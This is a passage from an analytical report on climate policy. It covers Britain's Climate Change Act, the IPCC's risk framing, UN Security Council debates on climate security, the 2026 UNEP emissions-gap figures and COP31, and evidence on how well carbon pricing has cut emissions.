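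Even so, the report was not the only influence on the British decision, which came just after large street protests and the House of Commons' declaration of a climate emergency. The advisers also found that cheaper technology had brought the expected cost of net zero down to what Parliament had accepted in 2008 for the 80 per cent target, so Britain may have raised its ambition without agreeing to pay more. A target for 2050 also imposes no immediate cost, and governments can lower it. In October 2025 New Zealand's government announced that it would lower the methane target to 14–24 per cent.

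Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 comes closest to turning iterative risk management into law. It works in a cycle:

1. Parliament sets the target for 2050.
2. Ministers propose a carbon budget, which caps the country's total emissions over five years. They must do so about twelve years before the period begins, after taking advice from the independent Climate Change Committee, and Parliament must approve the figure.
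3. The government publishes its policies for staying within the budget.
4. The committee reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government must reply.

The committee cannot impose a tax or close a power station, but ministers who reject its advice on a budget must publish their reasons, and campaigners can take the government to court. The High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans did not meet the Act's requirements. Under the Bush plan, a future president could decide not to revise anything, whereas British ministers break the law if they let the cycle lapse. A later Parliament can still repeal the Act, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to do so.

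The Act is an example of risk management that carries legal duties, but it doesn't show that the IPCC's wording led to such duties. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for such a law since 2005, and Parliament passed it years before the IPCC built a report around risk.

### Criticisms of the risk approach

The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn argued in 2015 that the IPCC's idea of risk was too narrow. Lempert and colleagues summarise this line of criticism as saying that IPCC authors relied too much on numerical probabilities, even where the evidence could not support them, and paid too little attention to extreme outcomes. For example, Pearce and Mahony recount that in 2007 IPCC authors left much higher estimates of sea level rise out of their headline findings because they could not agree on the new models behind them. The headline number was therefore reassuring, but it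 omitted some of the worst possibilities.

The IPCC has since changed how it defines risk and how it reports it. Under its 2020 guidance, authors may call something a risk without giving it a probability. In 2021, the IPCC projected a likely sea-level rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 under very high emissions, but said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres.

A deeper objection is that climate change is a "wicked" problem. With a simple risk, such as a weak bridge, people agree on what counts as failure and engineers can calculate its probability. But people disagree about whose losses from climate change count, and some fear the remedy more than the warming. No expert calculation can settle such disputes. IPCC authors partly accept this, which is why the burning embers diagram shows five kinds of risk separately instead of a single total. However, a government cannot work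 out from the separate bars how much to sacrifice for coral reefs.

Lempert and colleagues, most of whom have written for the IPCC, recommend methods for "deep uncertainty", where experts do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, how the system works or how to value the outcomes. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures, rather than predicting the most likely future and looking for the best policy in it. They find the conditions under which each policy fails and look for one that does tolerably well in most futures. People who disagree about the science or about values may still agree on such a policy. Water managers on the Colorado River have used these methods, and Costa Rica has used them to evaluate its climate pledge.

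The approach has mixed implications for costly restraint. If analysts include catastrophic futures in the test, a policy of slow emission cuts may fail it badly. But the approach also favours "low-regret" measures, which are worth having whatever happens. Such measures demand little sacrifice, so few people object to them.

### The seventh assessment

Governments now disagree over when the next IPCC reports should appear. The second of the Paris Agreement's five-yearly stocktakes is due to end at COP33 in late 2028. According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three working group reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, saying authors and reviewers need more time and a slower schedule would allow wider participation.

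The panel failed to agree on a schedule for its reports at six meetings in a row, most recently in Addis Ababa in October 2026. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four schedules still under consideration. All would deliver the physical science report by May 2028, but two would leave the mitigation report until 2029. Even under the fastest schedule, the reports on impacts and mitigation would come out after the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028.

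Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that governments agreed on a 2027 budget on 4 December 2026, averting a funding crisis, but put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had told Carbon Brief in April that the panel could publish everything by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a schedule before the end of 2026. Governments may therefore have to finish the stocktake, which is meant to guide their later emissions targets, without the IPCC's new assessments of impacts and mitigation.

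## Attempts to treat climate change as a security emergency

While the IPCC was settling on the language of risk, some governments took climate change to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose binding sanctions and authorise war, so it is the most likely place for governments to agree on exceptional global measures. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms, and the other five (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent. The presidency changes every month, and the country that holds it can usually choose a theme for debate. A debate therefore needs little more than one willing government, but a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

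### From the first debate to a shelved resolution

Britain called the UN Security Council's first debate on energy, security and climate in April 2007. According to *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2021), a history by the independent monitoring group Security Council Report, two large blocs of developing countries wrote in advance to object because they feared the Council would encroach on the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council. But not all developing countries agreed, and in 2009 Pacific island states persuaded the General Assembly to request a report on climate change and security. That report described climate change as a "threat multiplier", something that makes existing dangers worse, according to Climate Diplomacy.

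Germany called a second debate in July 2011 and asked the Security Council to adopt a statement. While members were still negotiating the text, the American ambassador, Susan Rice, told them that failure to agree would be "pathetic". They completed it during the debate. In the statement, the Council named the UN climate convention as the key instrument for dealing with climate change and expressed concern that its effects "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats" to peace. This remains the Council's only general statement on the subject.

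Supporters had more success with individual conflicts. In March 2017 Council members visited the Lake Chad region, where Niger's president, Mahamadou Issoufou, told them that the jihadist group Boko Haram would not have taken root if the lake had not shrunk. Most of the shrinkage happened before 1990, and Boko Haram's insurgency began in 2009, so the lake can be only part of the explanation. Later that month the Council passed a resolution on the region that mentioned climate change. Although the Council has the power to send troops, the resolution asked for "adequate risk assessments and risk management strategies", much the same vocabulary as the IPCC uses. Diplomats then copied this wording into resolutions on Somalia, Mali and other African conflicts.

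In 2020 Germany and nine other Security Council members drafted a resolution on climate and security in general. It would have given the UN a special envoy, climate advisers in its field missions and a report every two years. China and Russia disliked the draft, but the strongest opposition came from the United States under Donald Trump, whose ambassador reportedly said that Washington had ordered her mission to block it. Germany shelved the text, and the ten sponsors instead set up an informal expert group, which did not need the Council's consent. Russia declined to join, and China and India sent observers.

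### The veto of December 2021

Joe Biden's election removed the American objection, and Ireland and Niger tried again with a draft that Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, called relatively modest. It would have asked the Secretary-General to build climate risks into the UN's work on preventing conflict and to report on them by December 2023, but would not have required anyone to cut emissions. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described the draft's main purpose as symbolic.

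On 13 December 2021, twelve members of the UN Security Council voted for a draft resolution on climate change and security. Russia vetoed it, India also voted against it, and China abstained. Security Council Report's *S/2021/990* (2021) lists 113 co-sponsors, more than half of the UN's members.

The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, objected to a "generic, automatic connection" between climate change and security, which he said would turn "a scientific and socio-economic issue into a politicized question" (as quoted by VOA). He also argued that the draft would distract the Council from the real causes of particular wars. Research partly supports him. Leading social scientists interviewed by Katharine Mach and colleagues in 2019 ranked climate well below poverty, weak government and past violence as a cause of conflict so far. But a 2017 review by Kendra Sakaguchi and colleagues found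 that 62 per cent of studies linked climate variables to more conflict. Russia also earns much of its public revenue from oil and gas, so it may have had other reasons for objecting.

In *Action on Draft resolution on Security in the Context of Climate Change*, India's ambassador, Tirumurti (2021), accused the sponsors of "a desire to evade responsibility in the appropriate forum". Rich countries had not delivered the money they had promised for climate action. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, Tirumurti called on rich countries to provide $1 trillion, and objected to giving the subject to a body that does not work by consensus or reflect the interests of developing countries. China's ambassador complained that the draft ignored the need for deep emission cuts and could give rich countries new excuses to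 neglect their historical responsibilities.

Even some of the twelve countries that voted for the draft had doubts. Kenya, for example, did not co-sponsor it because it saw serious risks in passing such a text without broad agreement. Its ambassador asked what had changed for the draft's strongest supporters since the Glasgow climate conference a month earlier, where some of them had backed weakening developed countries' commitments.

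The dispute was mostly about who should act and who should pay. Six months before the vote, Security Council Report wrote that every Council member recognised climate change as an existential threat to human civilisation. India and China could accept that description and still refuse to let the Council take exceptional action, or even commission a report.

### The Council in 2025 and 2026

Further debates followed in 2023 and 2024. The Council's first formal meeting on the subject in 2025 came only in November, according to Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Sierra Leone held the presidency and chose to discuss both climate-driven security risks and the damage that war does to the environment. Its deputy foreign minister gave an example of the second, telling the Council how a decade of conflict had driven away wildlife and emptied farmland (UN News, 2025).

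By then the United States had again joined Russia and China in opposing a larger role for the Council. Trump, back in office, had told the General Assembly in September that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026), a policy brief from the Danish research institute DIIS, advised supporters not to seek a general resolution for now. It suggested defending the climate work already under way in eleven UN missions and, in some cases, speaking of floods and droughts instead of "climate change". Denmark, then on the Council, considered itself a champion of the subject but chose food crises as the theme of its main debate in August 2026.

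Climate work attached to a UN mission ends when the mission closes. In 2021, supporters got climate language into the mandate of the UN mission in Iraq, but that mission closed at the end of 2025. The UN's political mission in Somalia, where an environmental adviser had started work in 2020, was due to close in October 2026. Neither closure was about climate policy, but Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast August 2026* (2026) describes an American campaign to cut peace operations and take the UN "back to basics", which leaves less room for climate work.

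There was more activity outside the Council. In September 2026 the General Assembly pledged to help countries threatened by rising seas (Gearino, *Climate Crisis Is No Longer a ‘Distant Warning,’ UN Leader Says*, 2026). In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, appointed a special representative for climate security, one of the first such posts in the world, and told the COP31 conference that "climate is a national security issue". He also promised to put climate resilience, which means coping with climate change rather than preventing it, high on the agenda of Britain's G20 presidency (ABC News, *UK names a climate security envoy as island leaders warn*, 2026).

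### Apocalyptic language and ordinary measures

In *Politics for the Day after Tomorrow* (2012), Chris Methmann and Delf Rothe examined how people spoke and wrote about climate change in international politics, covering mitigation, adaptation and security. They found that speakers often described a coming apocalypse but proposed piecemeal, technical measures of the kind that risk managers use.

Methmann and Rothe argued that the apocalyptic images gave everyday risk management its authority, so the combination was neither an accident nor simple hypocrisy. They compared it with the Christian church, whose priests needed the prospect of the Last Judgement to guide the daily conduct of their congregations. On this view, emergency language and risk management support each other, and stronger warnings may produce only more risk management.

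Their reading shows that the two kinds of language occur together, but it cannot establish that one led to the other. Some caution about a causal link is warranted because governments had agreed on the climate convention's routine procedures in 1992, well before the Security Council first debated climate change. Apocalyptic language may have done too little to change the existing system.

### The comparison with terrorism

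After September 2001, by contrast, emergency language about terrorism did lead to emergency measures. *Emergency measures* compares terrorism with climate change in the United States, Britain and Australia, using each government's main security document of 2002 or 2003, opinion polls and the measures that followed. All three documents treated terrorism as a leading threat. The American one mentioned climate change only in passing, and the other two did not mention it. Nearly 90 per cent of Americans supported the war in Afghanistan in October 2001. Britain and Australia joined the United States in Afghanistan and Iraq, and gave their police and intelligence agencies wider powers.

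Governments did not ban mining or burning fossil fuels worldwide, impose sanctions on large emitters, or create an international body with the power to enforce climate pledges, all of which might count as equivalent measures against climate change.

Other differences besides the lack of an obvious enemy could explain the contrast. A terrorist attack is sudden, and a powerful state can respond alone, whereas no state can stop climate change by itself. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that Americans expected quick benefits from fighting terrorism at an acceptable cost, and expected neither from cutting emissions. But the American and Australian governments rejected climate policy as too expensive and still accepted the cost of invading Iraq. *Emergency measures* treats this as evidence that leaders' beliefs mattered more.

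Uncertainty did not hold these attempts back. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1 per cent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. The imagined programme of emission cuts described earlier was not worth its cost at a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, but under Cheney's rule it clearly would be.

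The comparison is a weaker test of emergency language, because none of the three governments tried to present climate change as an emergency in those years. The Biden administration later came closer when its 2022 security strategy called climate change potentially existential for all nations, but it did not follow this with exceptional measures.

The war on terror is also a weaker example of public sacrifice than its cost suggests. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2021 that the wars had cost the United States about $8 trillion, including future care for veterans. But the government borrowed heavily to pay for them and cut taxes in 2003, so most American households felt little of the cost at the time. They would be much more likely to notice the cost of a carbon tax or a ban on petrol cars.

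### Why no emergency on behalf of humanity has been accepted

An American president needed to persuade Americans, but macrosecuritization, which treats something as a threat to humanity or another group larger than a nation, requires persuading people in many countries at once. Buzan and Wæver, who developed the idea, considered the Cold War the clearest example because each side persuaded a whole alliance that its way of life was in danger.

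In his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to treat threats to all of humanity as security emergencies. He argued that the great powers are the most important audience to persuade, because little can happen without their agreement. Each of them can treat a danger as a threat to humanity, which calls for joint restraint, or as a matter of national security, which calls for staying ahead of rivals. The more they fear one another, the more they tend to treat it as a matter of national security.

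The Security Council's record supports the first part of this theory, since most governments were willing to go further and one great power was enough to stop them. The evidence that rivalry was the cause is more mixed. American policy on the Council reversed in 2021 and again in 2025 because a different party had won the presidency, while the rivalry with China continued throughout. In 1992, just after the Cold War, the great powers were on unusually good terms but still agreed on only a voluntary goal for emissions.

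*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) argues that the way people think about time makes it hard to treat global threats as security emergencies. Modern states assume that they will exist indefinitely. A warning that humanity may come to an end therefore implies that a world of sovereign states may be unable to protect it, which is uncomfortable for diplomats to accept. According to the paper, policymakers instead "eternalize" the threat, coming to see it as something humanity can live with forever.

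They trace this through negotiations over the international control of atomic energy in the 1940s and over climate change from 1987 to 1992. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities, with no veto over punishments. The Soviet Union refused, and the two countries learned to live with the bomb through deterrence. The climate convention, which aims to stabilise greenhouse gases while economic development continues, seems similarly permanent.

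Both attempts failed, so comparing them cannot show that a different view of time would have made either succeed. Self-interest would also explain much of what happened. The Soviet Union did not want to give up the chance to build a bomb while the Americans had one, and the United States did not want a binding limit on its emissions.

The diplomatic record is good evidence that the great powers are hard to persuade that climate change is an emergency. Since they have never jointly accepted this, the record is little help in judging whether emergency measures would cut emissions or last.

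### Whether governments should try

People who favour securitizing climate change expect it to bring attention, money and political priority. Attention did increase. The Wire counted seven Council debates on climate and security between 2018 and the end of 2021, up from two in the previous eleven years. *Emergency measures* cites research by Jarrod Hayes and Janelle Knox-Hayes suggesting that security language can win over some American sceptics, though Europeans respond better to arguments about justice or economics.

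Governments gave climate security much more attention than money. The UN's Climate Security Mechanism, set up in 2018 to help the organisation analyse climate-related security risks, began as a small team that relied on voluntary contributions. When security did become a higher priority in Europe, much of the new money went to weapons. In February 2025 Britain, which had started the Security Council's debates on climate change, announced that it would cut its foreign aid budget, which includes climate finance for poorer countries, from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income to pay for defence.

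Critics worry first about involving soldiers and border guards in climate policy. An Indian representative warned the UN Security Council in 2019 that security thinking brings "the wrong actors to the table". Goswami (2021), in *Russia blocks UN resolution on climate change fearing unwarranted western intervention*, attributed the Russian veto to a similar fear. The Council has not so far used force or sanctions over emissions, and it is unlikely to do so while three of its permanent members are among the largest emitters. Border enforcement is a more realistic concern. The Transnational Institute, a campaigning research group, calculated in *Global Climate Wall* (2021) that seven large emitters spent more than twice as much on border and immigration enforcement as on climate finance between 2013 and 2018. But governments have many reasons to police borders, and the figures do not show that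 climate warnings increased the spending.

Critics also argue that security language leads adaptation to crowd out mitigation. Security institutions have concentrated on adaptation, and Council members who supported climate action openly left emission cuts to the climate convention. But adaptation has not displaced mitigation worldwide. It received only about 5 per cent of climate finance in 2021 and 2022, according to the Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation.

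The Council's debates also show little sign of having damaged cooperation elsewhere. India feared a "parallel climate track", but governments concluded the Paris Agreement eight years after the first debate. National security can even be an argument for helping others. At COP31 the vice president of Seychelles called climate action fundamental to the country's national security and "our very survival", and asked for a stronger international fund to compensate for climate damage. The argument works less well for a large country that can afford to protect itself and leave others to cope.

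The fear of repression is better supported, at least in Britain. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency in 2019, but in 2022 and 2023 Parliament gave the police wider powers over protests and made it a crime for protesters to lock themselves to objects or to one another. In 2024 a court sentenced five climate activists to between four and five years in prison for planning to block the M25 motorway, though an appeal court later shortened the sentences. The emergency declaration did not protect the protesters who acted on it. However, ministers justified the new laws by the disruption that protesters caused, and the laws might have passed without any talk of a climate emergency.

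## The gap between goals, pledges and emissions

Whether people call climate change a risk or an emergency, the purpose of mitigation is to lower emissions, so the emissions record is an obvious place to look for results. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published a report on it every year since 2010. Each edition compares the emissions that governments are heading for with the emissions that would meet a temperature goal. The difference is the emissions gap, which researchers work out in four steps:

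1. They estimate how much the world emits now.
2. They project emissions in a later year, such as 2035, first assuming that governments keep their present policies and then assuming that they fulfil their NDCs.
3. They take a set of computer-modelled pathways that meet the temperature goal and read off the emissions in the same year.
4. They subtract the pathway figure from each projection.

To estimate warming, they extend each projection to 2100, assuming that governments continue with similar efforts, and calculate the resulting temperature.

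The gap between the goal and expected emissions has two parts. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year. The goal requires it to emit no more than 55 million in 2035, but it has pledged 85 million, and its policies will lead to 95 million. The ambition gap, between goal and pledge, is 30 million tonnes. The implementation gap, between pledge and policies, is 10 million. Even if the government kept its pledge, it would have to pledge deeper cuts to close the ambition gap.

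A small implementation gap can be the result of a weak pledge. If the same country had pledged 100 million tonnes, it would beat its target without any new effort. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist and a lead author of UNEP's 2026 report, wrote that countries on track for their pledges typically have targets much weaker than current trends would deliver (Rogelj (2026)). Russia met its Kyoto target in much the same way.

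### The figures for 2026

The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025, according to *UNEP* (2026), Carbon Brief's summary of the UNEP report. That is about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, but the uncertainty is 5.5 billion tonnes either way, so it is not yet clear whether emissions have stopped rising. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, about two-thirds of the total, rose again. Emissions from land use fell, partly because wildfires were less severe than in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the report's executive summary (reprinted on the blog Desdemona Despair, 2026).

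UNEP no longer considers it possible to stay within 1.5°C. Its main benchmark is now the lowest overshoot that still seems achievable, in which warming passes 1.5°C, peaks and returns to that level by 2100. The cuts below are relative to 2025 emissions:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut needed for the lowest overshoot | 18% | 45% |
| Cut if governments fulfil their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
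| Share of the needed cut that pledges deliver | 28–44% | 24–33% |

The pledges therefore deliver at most a third of the cut needed by 2035. In tonnes, the calculation is:

- Needed: 0.45 × 58.4 = 26.3 billion tonnes
- Pledged, at most: 0.15 × 58.4 = 8.8 billion tonnes
- Share: 8.8 ÷ 26.3 = about one-third

That would leave a gap of 17.5 billion tonnes, somewhat more than UNEP's figure of 16 billion because the percentages used here are rounded. UNEP's benchmark requires emissions to fall by 5.7 per cent a year between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges would cut them by only 1.2 to 1.6 per cent a year. Murray, in *Emissions Gap*, reported from an earlier edition that pledges would deliver only a third of the necessary cuts, so they have fallen well short for some time.

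Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that assesses governments' climate policies, published its own estimates a few weeks later in *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026). The two sets of warming estimates for 2100 are close:

| What governments do | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
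| Fulfil their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their long-term targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C, or 1.9°C counting every announced target |

The projections differ partly because they use different levels of confidence. Warming has a 66 per cent chance of staying below UNEP's figure of 2.8°C. *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (Jendrischik, 2026) puts the chance of warming above 3.4°C at 10 per cent. Climate Action Tracker normally gives the middle of its range, which warming has an even chance of exceeding, so its figure is lower for the same emissions.

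UNEP's 2.1°C estimate includes all net-zero targets, whereas Climate Action Tracker's 2.1°C estimate includes only binding long-term targets that governments have submitted. If a country's pledge is weaker than its likely emissions, Climate Action Tracker uses the likely emissions instead. UNEP uses Climate Action Tracker's data from 2025, so the two estimates are not independent and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

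On UNEP's figures, fulfilling the pledges for 2030 and 2035 would lower warming by only 0.2°C, and meeting the long-term targets as well would lower it by a further 0.5°C. Most of the promised improvement therefore depends on targets for around the middle of the century, which today's governments can announce with very little sacrifice.

Small year-to-year changes in projected warming are weak evidence of anyone's effort. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) put warming under the pledges at 2.3–2.5°C, down from 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier. But a change of method accounted for 0.1°C of that improvement, and the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement was about to cancel another 0.1°C. In 2026 the estimate went back up to 2.6°C, and the latest pledges had a negligible effect on it. *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026), published by IIASA, a research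 institute whose staff helped write the UNEP report, attributes the rise to changes in participation in the Paris Agreement and to revised figures for past emissions.

### Honest updating or a movable limit

Until 2025, UNEP measured the gap against pathways that modellers had built between 2015 and 2020. These allowed warming to exceed 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C, and assumed that emissions would start to fall in about 2020, but emissions kept growing. In 2026 UNEP switched to new pathways in which steep cuts begin in 2025. Warming on these pathways has a 66 per cent chance of peaking no higher than 1.7–1.8°C, and about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

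The new benchmark made the gap look smaller. Measured against it, the pledges would leave a gap of 16 billion tonnes in 2035, compared with 25 billion against the old one. The difference of 9 billion tonnes represents cuts that UNEP now considers out of reach. Rogelj warned that the smaller gap was not a sign of progress, because "the benchmark has worsened".

There is a good case for the update, because a government deciding what to do in 2026 cannot follow a pathway that required emissions to start falling in 2020. UNEP published the gap under both benchmarks and explained the difference. The new benchmark is more demanding in one respect, since the old one required cuts of 5.0 per cent a year from 2019. If anything, the admission came late. Less than a year earlier, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, had still said that the 1.5°C goal might remain "within reach", as Scientific American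 noted. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, insists that 1.5°C "is still the goal" and that the world must now approach it from above (Fortune (2026)).

But the new benchmark also leaves people later in the century to pay for cuts that governments did not make earlier. It requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century and storing it permanently. If all of this were done after 2050, it would mean removing more than 6 billion tonnes a year, which is more than the United States' current annual greenhouse gas emissions. UNEP says it is uncertain whether this is possible.

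The benchmark for 2°C has also loosened, although that limit can still be met. In 2025, UNEP called for emissions in 2035 to be 35 per cent below their 2019 level. The new figure is 24 per cent below the 2025 level, which was higher than the 2019 level. Meeting much the same limit would therefore require more of the cuts to come after 2035.

Some critics accept that overshoot is now unavoidable but object to how UNEP has responded. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticizes an earlier UNEP report, published in September, for mentioning a fossil fuel phase-out only once, in passing. Climate Action Tracker also plans for a peak of around 1.7°C, but wants warming to fall to 1.2–1.3°C by 2100 instead of stopping at 1.5°C.

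The new gap is a fair measurement, but 1.5°C has proved movable as a limit on what governments do, because no government faced a penalty when the world missed the pathway and the benchmark then moved to fit the emissions. The same could happen again, since the new pathways assume steep cuts from 2025 and emissions that year were about the same as the year before. UNEP warns that without such cuts the new pathways "will also slip away".

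### Slower growth and cheaper technology

The gap compares emissions with a goal, so it does not measure how much governments have achieved. Their record is better when compared with what would otherwise have happened. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015, and have grown by an average of 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate, they would have reached about 63 billion tonnes in 2025, nearly 5 billion more than the actual total.

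Projected warming has also fallen, from about 4°C before the Paris Agreement to 2.8°C under current policies (Kizhakedath, 2026, *UNEP Emissions Gap Report 2026*). In 2019, UNEP estimated that the world would warm by 3.2°C even if countries met their Paris commitments (Scoop, *UN emissions report*).

Climate policy explains some of the improvement since the 4°C projection. UNEP cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and evaluations of carbon prices and other measures support this. But solar power has also spread seven times faster than forecasters expected at the time of the Paris Agreement, according to Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, and few governments planned for that. Some of the improvement may also come from correcting forecasts that assumed too much growth in fossil fuels. Slower growth in heavy industry, especially in China, and the 2020 pandemic also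 held emissions down for reasons unrelated to climate policy.

Differences between sectors suggest that cost matters a great deal. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) finds fast progress only where "favourable economics are already within reach", as with solar panels, batteries and electric cars. Heavy industry, where clean methods usually cost more, lags. We would expect this if restraint depended mainly on affordable substitutes, however governments described the danger.

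Cheap technology has not yet been enough to bring fossil fuel emissions down. In 2025, clean sources met all the growth in global electricity demand, according to Climate Action Tracker. But electricity is only part of the energy people use, and the ETC calculates that clean electricity met about 40 per cent of the growth in total energy demand. Most of the rest came from fossil fuels.

Policy and cheap technology are also hard to separate because policy helped to make the technology cheap. From 2000, German households paid a surcharge on their electricity bills to support wind and solar power while both were still expensive. This created a market for manufacturers, and state-supported Chinese companies later drove prices down through mass production. The surcharge could reasonably count as costly restraint because it was a visible cost that households paid early.

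The slowdown since 2016 is therefore real, and some of it probably results from measures that were costly when governments adopted them. World emissions totals cannot show how much, or whether warnings about risk or emergency persuaded governments to adopt the measures.

### The failure of the Antalya pact

COP31 came a month after UNEP's report and gave governments a chance to respond to it. They failed to reach an overall agreement, the Antalya pact, which was a political statement that the conference's Turkish and Australian leaders had proposed.

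In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) of the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, blame the failure largely on the EU. The EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance. But the small group of countries that had blocked the fossil fuel language was also responsible.

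Unequal emissions intensify the long-running dispute over who should pay. Kizhakedath gives average emissions of 17.6 tonnes per person in the United States, 11.4 in China and 3.1 in India.

The pact's failure probably made little direct difference to emissions. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, governments had already agreed to transition away from fossil fuels, so the quarrel was largely about whether to repeat that commitment, and the pact would not have changed any country's NDC. Governments also did not reach consensus on their work programme for speeding up mitigation, or on guidance about what an NDC should contain. These failures were less prominent but bear more closely on the pledges, and both items move automatically to the next conference's agenda.

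Countries made more progress outside the formal negotiations. Carbon Brief reports that around 80 countries signed up to a global target of getting 35 per cent of final energy, the energy that reaches consumers, from electricity by 2035. Some coalitions of countries also promoted "roadmaps" for moving away from fossil fuels. These initiatives did not need the consent of Saudi Arabia or Russia, but any country could stay out of them.

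The round of pledges for 2035 has closed, and the next is due in 2030, though a country may strengthen its pledge at any time. UNEP estimates that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming.

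## Which costly climate policies were adopted, worked and lasted

Researchers measure what a climate policy achieved by comparing places that adopted it with places that did not. Many use a method called difference-in-differences.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose one province puts a price on carbon and its neighbour does not. Their yearly emissions, in millions of tonnes, are:

| | Before | After | Change |
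|---|---|---|---|
| Province with the carbon price | 100 | 97 | −3 |
| Neighbour | 80 | 85 | +5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −8 |

Emissions in the province that adopted the price fell from 100 million tonnes to 97 million. Difference-in-differences uses its neighbour's growth to estimate that, without the price, they would have risen to 105 million. By that estimate, the price cut emissions by 8 million tonnes, or 7.6 per cent. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute only 3 million tonnes to the price, and the later figures alone could suggest that it had failed, because the province still emits more than its neighbour.

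This works only if the two provinces would have followed parallel trends without the policy. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists further conditions that climate policies may not meet. Companies may react when a government announces a policy, years before it starts. Governments often introduce several policies at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. A policy may also affect the neighbouring province. If the carbon price made a steelworks move across the border with its 2 million tonnes of emissions, the real reduction would be only 4 million tonnes. The method would still report 8 million, because it would count the move both as a fall in one province and as a rise in the other.

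*Do municipal efforts ‘move the needle’ in reducing local greenhouse gas emissions?* examined emissions from American cities in 2010 and 2015. Cities that had completed an inventory of their emissions later cut household emissions by more than cities that had not. However, an inventory costs little, so this finding doesn't show that costly policies work. The inventories also may not have caused the cuts, since cities that make them may have residents who are keener to reduce emissions.

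### What carbon prices achieved

A government can price carbon by taxing it or by setting up an emissions trading system (ETS). In the usual ETS, the government caps total emissions and issues tradable allowances to companies up to that cap. Both policies make polluting expensive, so they are the clearest candidates for costly restraint.

The most thorough review is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* by Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024). They screened 16,748 studies and found 80 that measured the effect of a carbon price on emissions, covering 21 schemes. On average, emissions were 10.4 per cent lower than they would have been without the price. Almost half of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but leaving them out barely changed the average.

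Publication bias mattered more. Journals prefer striking results, so small studies that find no effect may never appear. When the reviewers kept only the estimates with enough statistical power, about 30 per cent of the total, the average reduction fell to 6.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.6 to 8.1), which is probably the better figure.

Higher carbon prices were not clearly associated with larger emissions cuts. The Chinese pilot schemes charged only $3–8 a tonne, yet their average estimated cut was 13.1 per cent, before correction for publication bias. The estimated cut was 7.3 per cent for the EU ETS, at about $20 a tonne, and 5.4 per cent for British Columbia's carbon tax, at about $18. China may have had cheaper ways to cut emissions, or other policies may have caused some of the reduction. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found evaluations of only 20 of the 73 carbon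 prices in force in 2023.

An earlier review estimated that carbon pricing cuts emissions by only 0 to 2 per cent a year, while Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues measured a lasting drop in the level of emissions. The two results differ less than they appear to, because a cut of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 7 per cent after seven years.

Kohlscheen, Moessner and Takáts (2024), in *Effects of carbon pricing and other climate policies on CO2 emissions*, show how a small effect can build up. Using data from 121 countries, they estimated that raising a carbon tax by $10 a tonne cuts emissions per person by 1.3 per cent at first. About 72 per cent of any change in a country's emissions carries over into the next year, so the long-run effect is:

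1.3 ÷ (1 − 0.72) = about 4.6 per cent

They found a similar effect for trading systems, though it was statistically significant in only five of nine versions of the model.

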